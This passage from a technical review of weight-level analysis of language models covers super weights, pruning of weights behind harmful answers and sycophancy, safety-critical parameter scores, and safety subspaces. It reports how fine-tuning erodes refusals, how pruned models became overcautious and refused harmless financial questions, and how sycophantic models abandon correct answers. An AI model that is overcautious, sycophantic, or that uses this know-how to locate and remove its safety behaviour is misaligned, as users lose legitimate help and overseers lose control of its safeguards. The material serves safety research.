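| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | magnitude | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | magnitude | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and even more in OLMo-7B, yet OLMo-7B still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly. This is possible because the test counts whichever of the four given answers has the lowest perplexity as the model's choice, so the right answer only has to be less improbable than the other three. Yu and colleagues list four super weights for OLMo-7B, but Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only two, which may also have limited the damage. Although OLMo-7B could no longer predict ordinary text, much of what it had learned about school science was evidently still in the remaining weights and still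 affected its output.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude from the last five rows that the collapse "does not universally apply to all LLMs". But those five models differ from the first five in how the weights were selected, so either the model or the selection method could explain the different result. The rows do show that magnitude is a poor way to find the weights whose removal breaks a model. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), and deleting them did nothing. This fits the original result in Llama-7B, where removing 7,000 large weights did less damage than removing a single smaller one. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports a consistent result in a small GPT model, where the largest down-projection weight in the layers with spikes was 2.30, compared with 2.86 in the network as a whole.

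*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models from the same families, including Llama-3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models, and reports that masking as few as three neurons can cause a collapse. In Gemma-7B, masking three neurons raised perplexity from 9.98 to about $6 \times 10^{21}$. A neuron has many weights, so this doesn't prove that those models have super weights. Running the spike test on the five models in the lower half of the table would check this directly.

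Some models may really lack super weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for spikes in several of these models and zeroed the weights that seemed to cause them. Only Qwen3-MoE lost the ability to write coherent text. Its three super weights lie in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identified as critical. Some spikes in Wesel's tests appeared with only one prompt, so the single-prompt method can produce false candidates.

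### Masking weights by weight times gradient

In their masking experiments, Datta and colleagues zeroed hundreds or thousands of weights at once, chosen by the Weight-Adjusted Gradient, $-wg$. They first trained LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on data for the kind of task being tested. The tests were HumanEval and HumanEval+ (writing short Python functions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning). For each task, they ranked all the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices together and zeroed those with the highest scores, the lowest scores or the largest absolute scores.

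Masking about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 parts per million, dropped LLaMA3.2-3B to near zero on most of the tests. The other two models collapsed or began to collapse within 2 parts per million. Masking the same number of weights chosen by gradient alone or by weight value alone didn't cause a consistent collapse. In one example, Qwen3-4B had to write a function for the mean absolute deviation of a list. With 4,000 weights masked by any of the three WAG rankings, it repeated documentation text or empty quotation marks and never reached the body of the function. All six versions with weights masked by gradient alone or by value alone wrote a correct function.

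The near-zero scores are not fully independent. Unlike ARC-Easy, all four tests required the model to write out its answer, so a model stuck repeating one word fails all four. The scores don't measure whether it could still have picked the right answer from a list, as OLMo-7B often could.

The WAG-selected weights are also concentrated in the last layers, while most super weights are near the start. The cancellation described above may link the two, because in Llama 3 8B the last feed-forward block cancels the massive activation. If masking removes the weights that do this, the massive activation will still be in the stream when the model computes its prediction. Datta and colleagues don't test this, but it would be easy to check by measuring the stream before and after the last layer of a masked model.

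Masking the lowest-scoring weights ruined the models just as masking the highest-scoring ones did, so at these extremes the sign of WAG is useless for choosing which weights to delete. A developer who removed many weights with strongly negative scores, thinking they were harmful, would break the model.

The size of the score may still be informative because of second-order rather than first-order effects. The gradient-based estimate of the second-order increase in loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(wg)^2$, is positive whether $wg$ is positive or negative, so deleting weights at either end of the WAG ranking would raise the loss considerably. On this reading, WAG works because it roughly approximates the second-order scores. Interactions between the masked weights could also explain the result, especially since so many of them share a layer. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights one at a time and then all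 together could separate the two explanations. If the separate effects add up to far less than the joint effect, interactions are responsible.

### What a collapse can explain

The model uses a super weight on practically every input, so removing it does a lot of damage. That damage doesn't help to explain a particular error, such as leaving Greg out of the division, because the spike also appears on problems the model gets right. Super weights also don't explain what a model learns when its developers fine-tune it into a chatbot. Yu and colleagues found them at the same coordinates in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B before and after that training.

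Language processing doesn't require this mechanism, either. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing how the model normalises its vectors, with no loss in language modelling. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model of 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer, that never developed the usual outliers. A collapse is therefore evidence about how one trained model turned out, and doesn't establish that the deleted weight performs a step any model needs to write English or do arithmetic.

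Scaling a super weight is also a poor way to control a model's behaviour. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and found that some amplification raised average accuracy a little. In Llama-7B, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, rose from 73.5% to 74.1%, while accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 56.9% to 56.8%. Gains this small could come from picking the best of several factors after seeing the scores, and even if they are real, they don't correspond to any one behaviour.

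Knowing which weights make a model collapse when removed does help to diagnose one kind of failure, a similar collapse. If a compressed or corrupted copy of Llama-7B produces strings of commas, its super weight is an obvious place to look. An engineer can compare the stored value with the original, restore it and see whether the text recovers.

### Protecting the weights in compression

It's better still to avoid the damage. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, often four, which allow 16 different values. The simplest method spaces these values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in a block and rounds every weight to the nearest one. If the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the values are 0.013 apart. Adding a single weight of 1.5 widens the gap to 0.107, so all the other weights get rounded to three values. Clipping the large weight would restore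 the finer spacing, but it may ruin the model if that weight is a super weight.

Yu and colleagues clip the outliers, round the block, and then restore the super weight at its original 16-bit precision. With this change, accuracy fell less as they used larger blocks, which take up less memory. They treat super activations similarly when rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits. For Llama-7B, simple rounding raised perplexity from 5.68 to 5.83, and restoring the super activation brought it down to 5.74. SmoothQuant, a more elaborate method that needs sample data, reached 5.71. In Mistral-7B, restoring the super activation hardly helped (5.32 to 5.31, compared with 5.25 uncompressed). These are single figures without error bars.

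Datta and colleagues tested WAG for the same purpose. They divided each weight matrix into groups of 128 columns, kept the top 5% or 10% of groups at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits. They chose which groups to keep at random or by magnitude, the Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS) score, the average of $|\mathrm{WAG}|$, or OBS and WAG combined. The figures below are percentages of programming problems solved, averaged over HumanEval and HumanEval+ and over the 5% and 10% settings, with standard errors over three runs.

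| Model | Random | Magnitude | OBS | WAG | OBS and WAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 29.2 ± 2.4 | 29.7 ± 1.7 | 34.8 ± 0.5 | 35.2 ± 1.6 | 36.1 ± 0.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 52.3 ± 0.2 | 52.7 ± 0.4 | 52.4 ± 1.5 | 53.3 ± 1.3 | 53.6 ± 0.2 |

WAG's lead over OBS is 0.5 points on the smaller model and 0.8 on the larger, well within the errors. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so one problem is worth 0.6 points. WAG's six-point lead over random choice on LLaMA3.2-3B is more convincing, at about twice its standard error, though it comes from only three runs. The combined score has the best average on both models and the smallest errors among the non-random methods, so adding WAG to OBS may help even if WAG alone doesn't beat OBS.

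But this experiment doesn't protect the weights whose removal caused the collapse. It averages $|\mathrm{WAG}|$ over each group, which dilutes a few extreme scores among many ordinary ones, and it keeps the same share of groups in every matrix, regardless of where the extreme weights are. A more direct test would keep only the 1,500 or so highest-ranked weights of LLaMA3.2-3B at 16 bits. Storing their values and positions would take about ten kilobytes.

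## Can a map isolate the weights behind one behaviour?

Super weights matter for almost everything a model does. To explain why a model leaves Greg out of the division, a developer would need to find weights that matter for that mistake but hardly matter for other text. The usual way to look for such weights is to make two maps and subtract one from the other.

Suppose the developer collects a few hundred sharing problems in which the model left out the person who found the money, together with its wrong answers. A behaviour map scores each weight by how much less likely those answers should become without it. An ordinary map scores the same weights on everyday requests. With made-up scores for six weights, the result might look like this:

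| Weight | Score on the sharing mistake | Score on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| B | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The top three weights for the mistake are A, B and C, and the top three for ordinary requests are A, C and E. Removing the ordinary set from the behaviour set leaves one weight:

$$\{A, B, C\} \setminus \{A, C, E\} = \{B\}$$

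The answer depends on the two cut-offs. If the developer protects only the top two ordinary weights, A and E, then C also stays on the list. D never makes the list because its score on the mistake is too low, even though its scores are the most one-sided of the six (twenty to one).

A graded score avoids the sharp cut-offs. Subtracting the ordinary score from the behaviour score gives 6.6 for B, 3.0 for C, 1.9 for D and 0.5 for A. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) uses a similar graded contrast. It notes that a set difference can exclude large weights that matter much more for the target behaviour than for ordinary text, but it doesn't claim that the graded version is always better.

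### The weights behind harmful answers

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a set difference to look for the weights behind harmful answers. Its main experiments cover three open chat models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Their behaviour map uses the same signed product of weight and gradient as Datta and colleagues, averaged over 412 harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Weights rank highest if deleting them should make those answers less likely. The ordinary map uses 412 everyday instructions and answers, with safety-related ones filtered out. Here they take the absolute value of the product, to protect any weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction.

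They then prune the weights in the top fraction $q$ of the behaviour map but not in the top fraction $p$ of the ordinary map. They chose $p$ and $q$ on separate validation requests, aiming for low harmfulness with little loss of factual accuracy. For Llama, $q$ was 0.004% and $p$ was 0.07%.

The pruned sets made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model. For Llama, that is at most about 80,000 of the roughly 300,000 weights in the top fraction $q$. The subtraction must therefore have discarded at least about 70% of the weights that scored highest for harmful answers. A model needs most of the same weights to write harmless answers as it does to write harmful ones.

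Refusals are brittle, so a model that declines a request may still be able to answer it. Orgad and colleagues also tested the models in conditions where they don't reliably refuse. The harmful requests came from the same collection as the pruning examples. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving low scores to answers that agreed to help but contained nothing specific. Orgad and colleagues reported the following figures for two of the models before and after pruning.

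| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |
| Mean accuracy on reasoning and language tests | 63% → 58% | 66% → 62% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests recognised as harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
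| Quality of explanations of why a request is harmful (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The pruned models lost four or five percentage points on ordinary abilities, which is not negligible but is far from a collapse. Instruction following suffered most, partly because the models became overcautious and refused requests they should have answered.

In the hardest test, on a different collection of requests, pruning reduced harmfulness much less for two of the models. Llama's harmfulness score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. After pruning, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 and Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.46. On requests from the pruning collection, the best settings had reduced all three models' scores by 82% or more in the same kind of test, while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five points. Some of the difference must come from choosing those settings after seeing the scores. Across five other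 kinds of test, the reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99%.

Pruning the weights found with one kind of harmful request also reduced other kinds of harmful output. Orgad and colleagues sorted the pruning examples by category and, for each pair of categories, removed any request that belonged to both. They then used one category to find the weights and tested the pruned model on the other. Pruning the weights found with malware requests alone reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and nearly every other pair of categories gave a similar result. Writing malware takes different knowledge from writing hate speech, so the pruned weights presumably support something that the different kinds of harmful answer have in common, rather than storing facts about either subject.

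### Pruning other weights instead

Deleting tens of thousands of weights might reduce harmful output simply because it slightly damages the model. To check this, Orgad and colleagues pruned randomly chosen weights that resembled the selected ones in nearly every respect except their scores.

For the control, they pruned as many weights from each matrix as the real procedure had. The matrices were the query, key, value and output matrices and the three feed-forward matrices of every layer. Within each matrix, they sorted the weights selected by the real procedure into 20 bins by magnitude. For each bin, they randomly drew the same number of unselected weights from the same magnitude range, or from neighbouring bins if that range ran out. The random set therefore shared no weights with the selected set but had almost the same magnitudes and the same distribution over layers and kinds of matrix.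 They repeated the procedure with three random draws.

In all three models and all four test conditions, pruning these random weights left harmfulness scores indistinguishable from those of the intact model and scores on ordinary tasks almost unchanged. So the number, size and approximate location of the pruned weights can't explain the fall in harmful output.

This control is much better than those in most pruning experiments, but it is still fairly easy to beat, because hardly any individual weight in a model of this size matters for anything. Orgad and colleagues also deliberately left rows and columns unmatched, since the choice of neurons is part of what they wanted to test. If the selected weights are concentrated in a few neurons, the random ones won't be.

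A stricter control left the selected weights alone and pruned the next ones in the ranking. This also reduced harmful output. In one of the milder tests it worked nearly as well as pruning the top-ranked set, but in the hardest test it did clearly worse, especially in the Qwen models. The ranking is therefore informative, but there is no sharp boundary between weights that support harmful answers and weights that don't.

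They also used the method to select weights for answering trivia questions. Pruning those weights reduced factual accuracy and harmful output together, in rough proportion. So there are some behaviours the method can't cleanly separate from the rest of the model. The comparison is slightly unfair to factual knowledge, though, because a harmful answer usually needs facts to be useful, while a trivia answer doesn't need anything harmful.

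Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field, such as medicine, can make it malicious on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues also selected weights for this behaviour and pruned them before the fine-tuning. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but it spread much less to other subjects. Pruning the weights for harmful answers instead reduced emergent misalignment only in some cases and by less, so the two sets of weights are not interchangeable.

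### From a pruned set to a mechanism

These controls support the claim that pruning this particular set lowers harmful output, but they are not enough to show that the set is the mechanism of harmful output. Orgad and colleagues don't claim that it is, and describe their result as "necessity but not sufficiency".

The weights aren't even strictly necessary for harmful answers, since the pruned Llama still gave some, scoring 0.35 in the hardest test. Further training also brought much of the harmful output back, so the remaining weights must still contain most of the knowledge.

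The set has no compact location, and pruning only part of it has less effect than pruning all of it. When Orgad and colleagues pruned only the selected weights in the first half of Qwen2.5-14B's layers, the model scored 0.70 in the hardest test, and when they pruned only those in the second half, it scored 0.63. The intact model had scored 0.64 in the same kind of test on the other collection, so pruning either half alone seems to have had little effect, yet pruning both brought the score down to 0.13. This looks like the interaction between $a$ and $b$ in the two-weight model. In Llama, pruning the selected weights in a run of 16 layers was enough for the full effect, but pruning those in any of the eight-layer runs they tried within it did not bring the score below 0.61.

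Orgad and colleagues point out that testing sufficiency by keeping only the selected weights and zeroing the rest makes the model collapse. Any small set would fail this test, since a model can't write a sentence with a thousandth of a percent of its weights. A more informative test would be to copy the set into a related model that lacks the behaviour and see whether the behaviour appears. *Weight Patching* does something similar with attention heads and neurons.

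A set of weights can also pass every test of necessity because the behaviour shares a cause with something else. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a clear case of this when they applied the same pruning method to factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something false. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they pruned 1,000 weights that scored high on 512 sycophantic answers and low on neutral questions and general instructions.

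The pruned models gave in to users less often, including on questions from a new dataset and under new kinds of pressure. They performed about as well as the original models on ordinary tasks and could still learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt. Taken alone, these results might suggest that the 1,000 weights are a sycophancy mechanism.

But the pruned models were also less responsive to experts, reference works and the results of software tools. When a model started with a wrong answer and a reliable source gave the right one, it corrected itself less often than before pruning. Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using examples of models following reliable sources, with no user opinions. About a third of the 1,000 weights selected were also in the sycophancy set. Two random sets of 1,000 among billions of weights would share almost none, while repeating the sycophancy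 selection on resampled examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. At least part of the sycophancy set therefore supports revising an answer in light of new information, which a sycophantic model does too readily.

The ordinary map couldn't have revealed this, because its examples didn't include a model revising an answer for a good reason. A contrastive map can only rule out alternative functions that the ordinary dataset covers. In the experiment on harmful answers, the filter had removed safety-related requests from that dataset, so the contrast can't distinguish weights for giving harmful help from weights for dealing with any subject the model has learned to be careful about.

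Several results suggest that the subject of a request matters. Orgad and colleagues asked the models for harmless financial advice, a field in which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of these questions, up from 2.3%. The pruned Qwen models usually still answered, but the 14B model apologised first in 73% of cases and the 32B model in 46%. The intact Qwen models never apologised first. The pruned Llama also misclassified about a third of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. When a pruned model couldn't refuse, it often answered harmful requests by repeating a single letter or phrase, although it still answered trivia questions coherently.

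The models' training history also fits this explanation. Pruning could cut harmful output by 92% in the chat version of Llama while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five points, but by only 48% in the version without chat or safety training. OLMo-3-7B is an open model with public checkpoints from each training stage. In the hardest test, with accuracy allowed to fall by up to ten points, pruning reduced its harmful output by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94% after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer good responses to bad ones. These weights seem to become separable when a model learns which requests to decline. Orgad and colleagues call this "mechanistic compression" and note that the checkpoints also differ in how much training they have had, so a controlled experiment would have to confirm the cause.

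However, losing the ability to recognise harmful subjects doesn't explain everything, because both pruned models in the table still recognised at least 90% of harmful requests. By default they refused nearly every request to explain the harm, but the explanations they could still produce were coherent and mostly good. Since an explanation deals with the same subject as a harmful answer, the pruned weights must matter more for complying than for discussing the subject. One could test how much more by adding harmless answers on sensitive subjects, such as a hospital leaflet about poisoning or a guide to pensions, to the ordinary dataset and selecting the weights again. If pruning the newly selected weights hardly affected harmful output, the original weights mattered mostly for discussing the subject.

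### Protecting safety without a mechanism

A map can help protect a behaviour even if it hasn't isolated a mechanism. For this purpose, a developer only needs to know which changes to the weights would do damage. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, propose a score called Expected Safety Impact (ESI). It starts from a safety value for the whole model:

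$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is an answer the model generates, and $s(y)$ is the probability that a separate judge model gives to the answer being safe. If the judge gives 0.9 to half of the answers and 0.5 to the other half, $S$ is 0.7. For small changes $\Delta\theta_i$ to the weights, the safety value changes by

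$$\Delta S \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\, \Delta\theta_i$$

To rank the weights, one has to assume how much each is likely to change. Ranking by gradient assumes equal changes, and ranking by the SNIP score assumes equal percentage changes. Qi and colleagues use a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ instead:

$$\mathrm{ESI}_i = \left|\, \sigma_i\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i} \,\right|$$

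The ESI paper doesn't explain how a single weight in a single copy of a model can have a standard deviation. $\sigma$ is presumably the spread of the weights in the same matrix or layer. If so, ESI ranks the weights within a matrix by their gradients alone, and $\sigma$ only affects comparisons between matrices.

The gradient is awkward to compute because the model chooses one token at a time. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves the chosen token as it was and occasionally switches it to another, so there is no slope to follow. Qi and colleagues replace each chosen token with a weighted mixture of all tokens:

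$$\tilde{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{l + g}{\tau}\right)$$

The vector $l$ contains the model's scores for the possible tokens, $g$ is random noise that imitates sampling, and a low temperature $\tau$ puts almost all of the mixture on one token. A fixed matrix then converts the mixture to the judge's vocabulary, and the chain rule gives the gradient of the judge's verdict with respect to the model's weights.

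ESI doesn't subtract a map of ordinary tasks, so it isn't a contrastive score. Qi and colleagues tested it by disturbing the weights it ranked highest. This changed the models' safety far more than disturbing the same number of weights chosen at random or for their high SNIP or Wanda scores.

In dense models, which use all their feed-forward weights on every token, many of the highest-scoring weights are in the middle layers, particularly in the attention value matrices. In mixture-of-experts models, they are mostly in the experts of the late layers. The layer profiles behind this finding sum the scores of all the weights in each layer. Experts contain most of these models' weights, which would raise their total even if no individual weight had an unusually high score, but wouldn't explain why the late layers stand out.

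Qi and colleagues used the map in two ways. To make an unsafe model safer, they used a method they call Safety Enhancement Tuning, which fine-tunes only the top 1% of weights on safe responses for 100 steps. The figures below show the percentage of harmful requests that Llama3-8B fully complied with on two benchmarks, after training on one of their two safety datasets.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
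|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 62.5 |
| Random 1% of weights | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| LoRA | 26.9 | 43.8 |
| SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA designed for safety | 22.1 | 37.4 |
| Top 1% of weights by ESI | 7.4 | 19.1 |
| All weights | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Training 1% of the weights achieved nearly as much as training all of them. It left benchmark scores for mathematics, general knowledge and programming almost unchanged, whereas full fine-tuning lowered them. The large advantage over random weights is expected, because the importance score selects the weights for which a step of a given size changes the safety value most. The result shows that these weights are efficient to train, but it could occur even if safety was not stored in them beforehand.

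The other use, Safety Preserving Adaptation, teaches a new task to a model that is already safe, since ordinary fine-tuning often makes such models less safe. Qi and colleagues froze the weights with high ESI scores and trained only the 10% with the lowest. When they trained the chat version of Llama3-8B on school mathematics this way, its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 78.0%, and its rate of full compliance on HarmBench rose from 15.0% to 15.6%. Training a random 10% of the weights gave almost the same accuracy, 77.8%, but raised compliance to 26.1%. Across three models and three tasks, compliance rose by at most 1.1 points on HarmBench and by 1.7 to 2.0 points on WildJailbreak, so the 1% limit stated in the abstract is slightly too low.

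This is a practical benefit, with no visible loss of performance on the new task. However, the method freezes 90% of the model, so it doesn't show that the top-ranked weights in particular need protection. Training might be safe mainly because the lowest-ranked weights have so little influence on safety. Freezing only the top 1% and training a random tenth of the rest would show whether protecting a small critical set is enough.

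## Do maps of the same behaviour agree with one another?

Each map in the pruning experiments came from a particular set of examples. Suppose a developer maps the sharing mistake, then maps it again using a few hundred new problems in which the model leaves out Greg. If the second map selects different weights, at least one map partly reflects its examples rather than the mistake. Li and colleagues set a strict standard for convergent identifiability, under which the maps should match exactly even if each dataset covers a different kind of harmful request.

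They measure the agreement between $n$ selected sets by intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights in all the sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(S_1, \dots, S_n) = \frac{|S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_n|}{|S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n|}$$

The score is 1 for identical sets and 0 if no weight is in all of them.

### How to read an overlap score

If three maps select $\{A,B,C,D\}$, $\{A,B,C,E\}$ and $\{A,B,D,E\}$, any two of them share three of the five weights they select in total, so their IoU is 0.6. All three share only $A$ and $B$, so the joint IoU is 0.4. Adding another map cannot enlarge the intersection or shrink the union, so the joint IoU can only fall or stay the same.

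IoU can be much lower across ten sets than across two. Suppose each map selects 100 weights, of which 80 are the same in every map and 20 appear in no other map. Two of these maps have an IoU of $80/120 = 0.67$, while all ten have an IoU of $80/(80+200) = 0.29$. A low joint IoU can therefore come from maps that share 80% of their weights. Pairs can overlap less than this in other arrangements, but if ten sets of equal size have a joint IoU of 0.28, an average pair must share at least about 65% of its weights.

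Chance overlap depends on the size of the sets. If each map picked a random fraction $q$ of the weights, the expected score would be roughly

$$\frac{q^n}{1-(1-q)^n}$$

The overlap expected by chance between two maps, measured as intersection over union, is 0.005 when each selects $q = 1\%$ of the weights, 0.05 at 9% and 0.11 at 20%. For ten maps it is practically zero. In a model with 7 billion weights, ten random selections of 9% would share less than one weight on average. Almost any overlap among ten maps therefore exceeds chance, but this is weak evidence that they agree about a particular behaviour, because maps of any behaviour will share the weights that the model needs for all text.

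### Ten safety maps of one model

Li and colleagues applied each of the four safety-mapping methods to several open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Two of the methods are closely related to scores described earlier. One selects the top 1% to 9% of weights in each matrix by SNIP or Wanda score, computed on 128 harmful requests paired with refusals. The other, NLSR, trains LoRA matrices for safety on 2,000 examples and selects the largest 20% of their entries.

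SafeNeuron selects the rows and columns whose removal most changes the model's internal activations and keeps only those that rank highly for all 200 harmful requests. SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive middle layers.

Li and colleagues ran each method on ten datasets of equal size. One came from the source the method's inventors used, and the other nine were sampled from a public collection of harmful requests. They repeated the comparison after removing the weights for ordinary requests from each set of weights. The ranges below cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cut-offs.

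| Method | Unit | IoU of ten sets | IoU without utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | row or column | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | LoRA entry | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA entry | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | LoRA entry | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| SafeLayer | run of layers | no stable region | no stable region |

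Li and colleagues describe the overlap as low to moderate and conclude that the methods don't find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. This is right by their definition, under which such a region would score 1. But most of these scores are compatible with considerable agreement between any two maps. Even the lowest SNIP score before the subtraction, 0.28, means that two maps share about two thirds of their weights on average.

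Wanda's higher IoU is weak evidence that it is better at finding the weights involved in safety. A Wanda score depends partly on the weight's magnitude, which is the same for every dataset, so two Wanda maps of unrelated behaviours would also overlap substantially. The effect of utility subtraction fits this explanation. In Llama-2-7B, removing the top 2% of weights for ordinary requests from the top 1% for harmful ones lowers Wanda's IoU from 0.57 to 0.27 and SNIP's from 0.29 to 0.18.

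Subtracting weights lowers the IoU only if it removes a larger proportion of the intersection than of the union. The fall from 0.29 to 0.18 means that a weight that appears in all ten SNIP maps was about 38% less likely to survive the subtraction than the average weight in the union. Much of the agreement between safety maps therefore comes from weights that also matter for ordinary requests.

The 0.01 for NLSR in Mistral-7B needs separate treatment. Any two random selections of 20% already share a fifth of their entries, and a joint IoU of 0.01 is compatible with hardly more than that. Different data can't easily explain it, because all ten NLSR datasets came from the same collection. One possible cause is that a LoRA update $BA$ doesn't determine the entries of $B$ and $A$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

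$$(BM)(M^{-1}A) = BA$$

so two training runs could produce the same change to the model while their largest entries were in different places. Comparing the products $BA$ would show whether this happened.

SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first gave consistent results. The first stage compares the model's activations for pairs of harmless requests with those for pairs of one harmless and one harmful request. In all ten datasets, the two kinds of pair began to diverge in about the same middle layers. The second stage scales the weights in a range of layers, extends the range, and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?". The range should end at the layer where this count is highest, or lowest if the scaling makes the weights smaller.

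Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published refusal counts. The code for identifying refusals wasn't available, so they used GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed well with a human rater. On three datasets of such questions, the peaks for Llama 2 came at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. So the layers where activations start to separate harmful from harmless requests seem to be a stable property of the model, but a developer can't tell from this which layers' weights to adjust.

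### How much the choice of examples matters

Nine of the ten datasets usually came from the same collection, which made their maps more likely to agree. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and recalculated the IoU without utility weights. The score fell by 3.3% when the last addition was another sample from the shared collection, and by 23.7% when it was the dataset from the other source. A developer who checked a map only against fresh samples from the same collection would have wrongly thought that it had converged.

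They also made datasets that each covered one kind of harm: five for SNIP and Wanda, including cybercrime, drugs and violence, and twelve for SafeNeuron. They used a text-embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to measure how similar two datasets were in meaning. For SNIP and Wanda, more similar datasets tended to give more similar maps, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. But five datasets make only ten pairs, and for SNIP on Llama-2-7B the correlation wasn't statistically significant. For SafeNeuron the correlations were weaker, at 0.12 to 0.28. At least some of these maps probably depend on the topic of the requests as well as on the refusal they have in common.

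### Directions that carry more than safety

A behaviour might have no stable set of individual weights and still depend on a stable *direction*, a pattern of change across a whole weight matrix. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the weights of the base model from those of its aligned version, which the developer had trained to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. A singular value decomposition then splits the difference $\Delta$ into simple patterns, ordered from largest to smallest:

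$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The first $k$ vectors $u_i$ span a candidate safety subspace. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $U_k$, the projection $P_k = U_k U_k^\top$ keeps the part of any later update that lies in this subspace, and $I - P_k$ keeps the rest. For example, if an update is $(3, 4)$ and the subspace is the first axis, $P_k$ keeps $(3, 0)$, which has 9/25, or 36%, of the update's squared length.

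Alignment training teaches models much besides safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues also made a narrower version of the subspace by fine-tuning base models only on safe answers.

They next fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and projected both updates onto the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematical one. It contained about the same share of each, and no more than a random subspace of the same size did.

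The directions were still unusually influential. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after Ponkshe and colleagues kept only part of each update. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.74 |
| Random half of the directions | 25% | 2.09 |
| Top half of the directions | 26% | 2.61 |
| All | 30% | 3.41 |

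In all five models, the top half increased both mathematics accuracy and harmfulness more than a random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions, and that they amplify useful and harmful learning equally. The first claim fits the data better than the second. In Llama 2 7B, the top half retained 52% of the harmful training's effect, compared with 21% for a random half. For mathematics, the top half retained 60% and a random half 50%. The advantage in mathematics was only one or two points in each model, so the directions may be somewhat more important for harmful behaviour.

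The next test matters more to developers because it resembles a possible defence. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate but lowered accuracy less, so targeting the supposed safety directions was worse than choosing directions at random.

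Safety might still lie in some other subspace, so they also compared the main directions of the different updates with each other:

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

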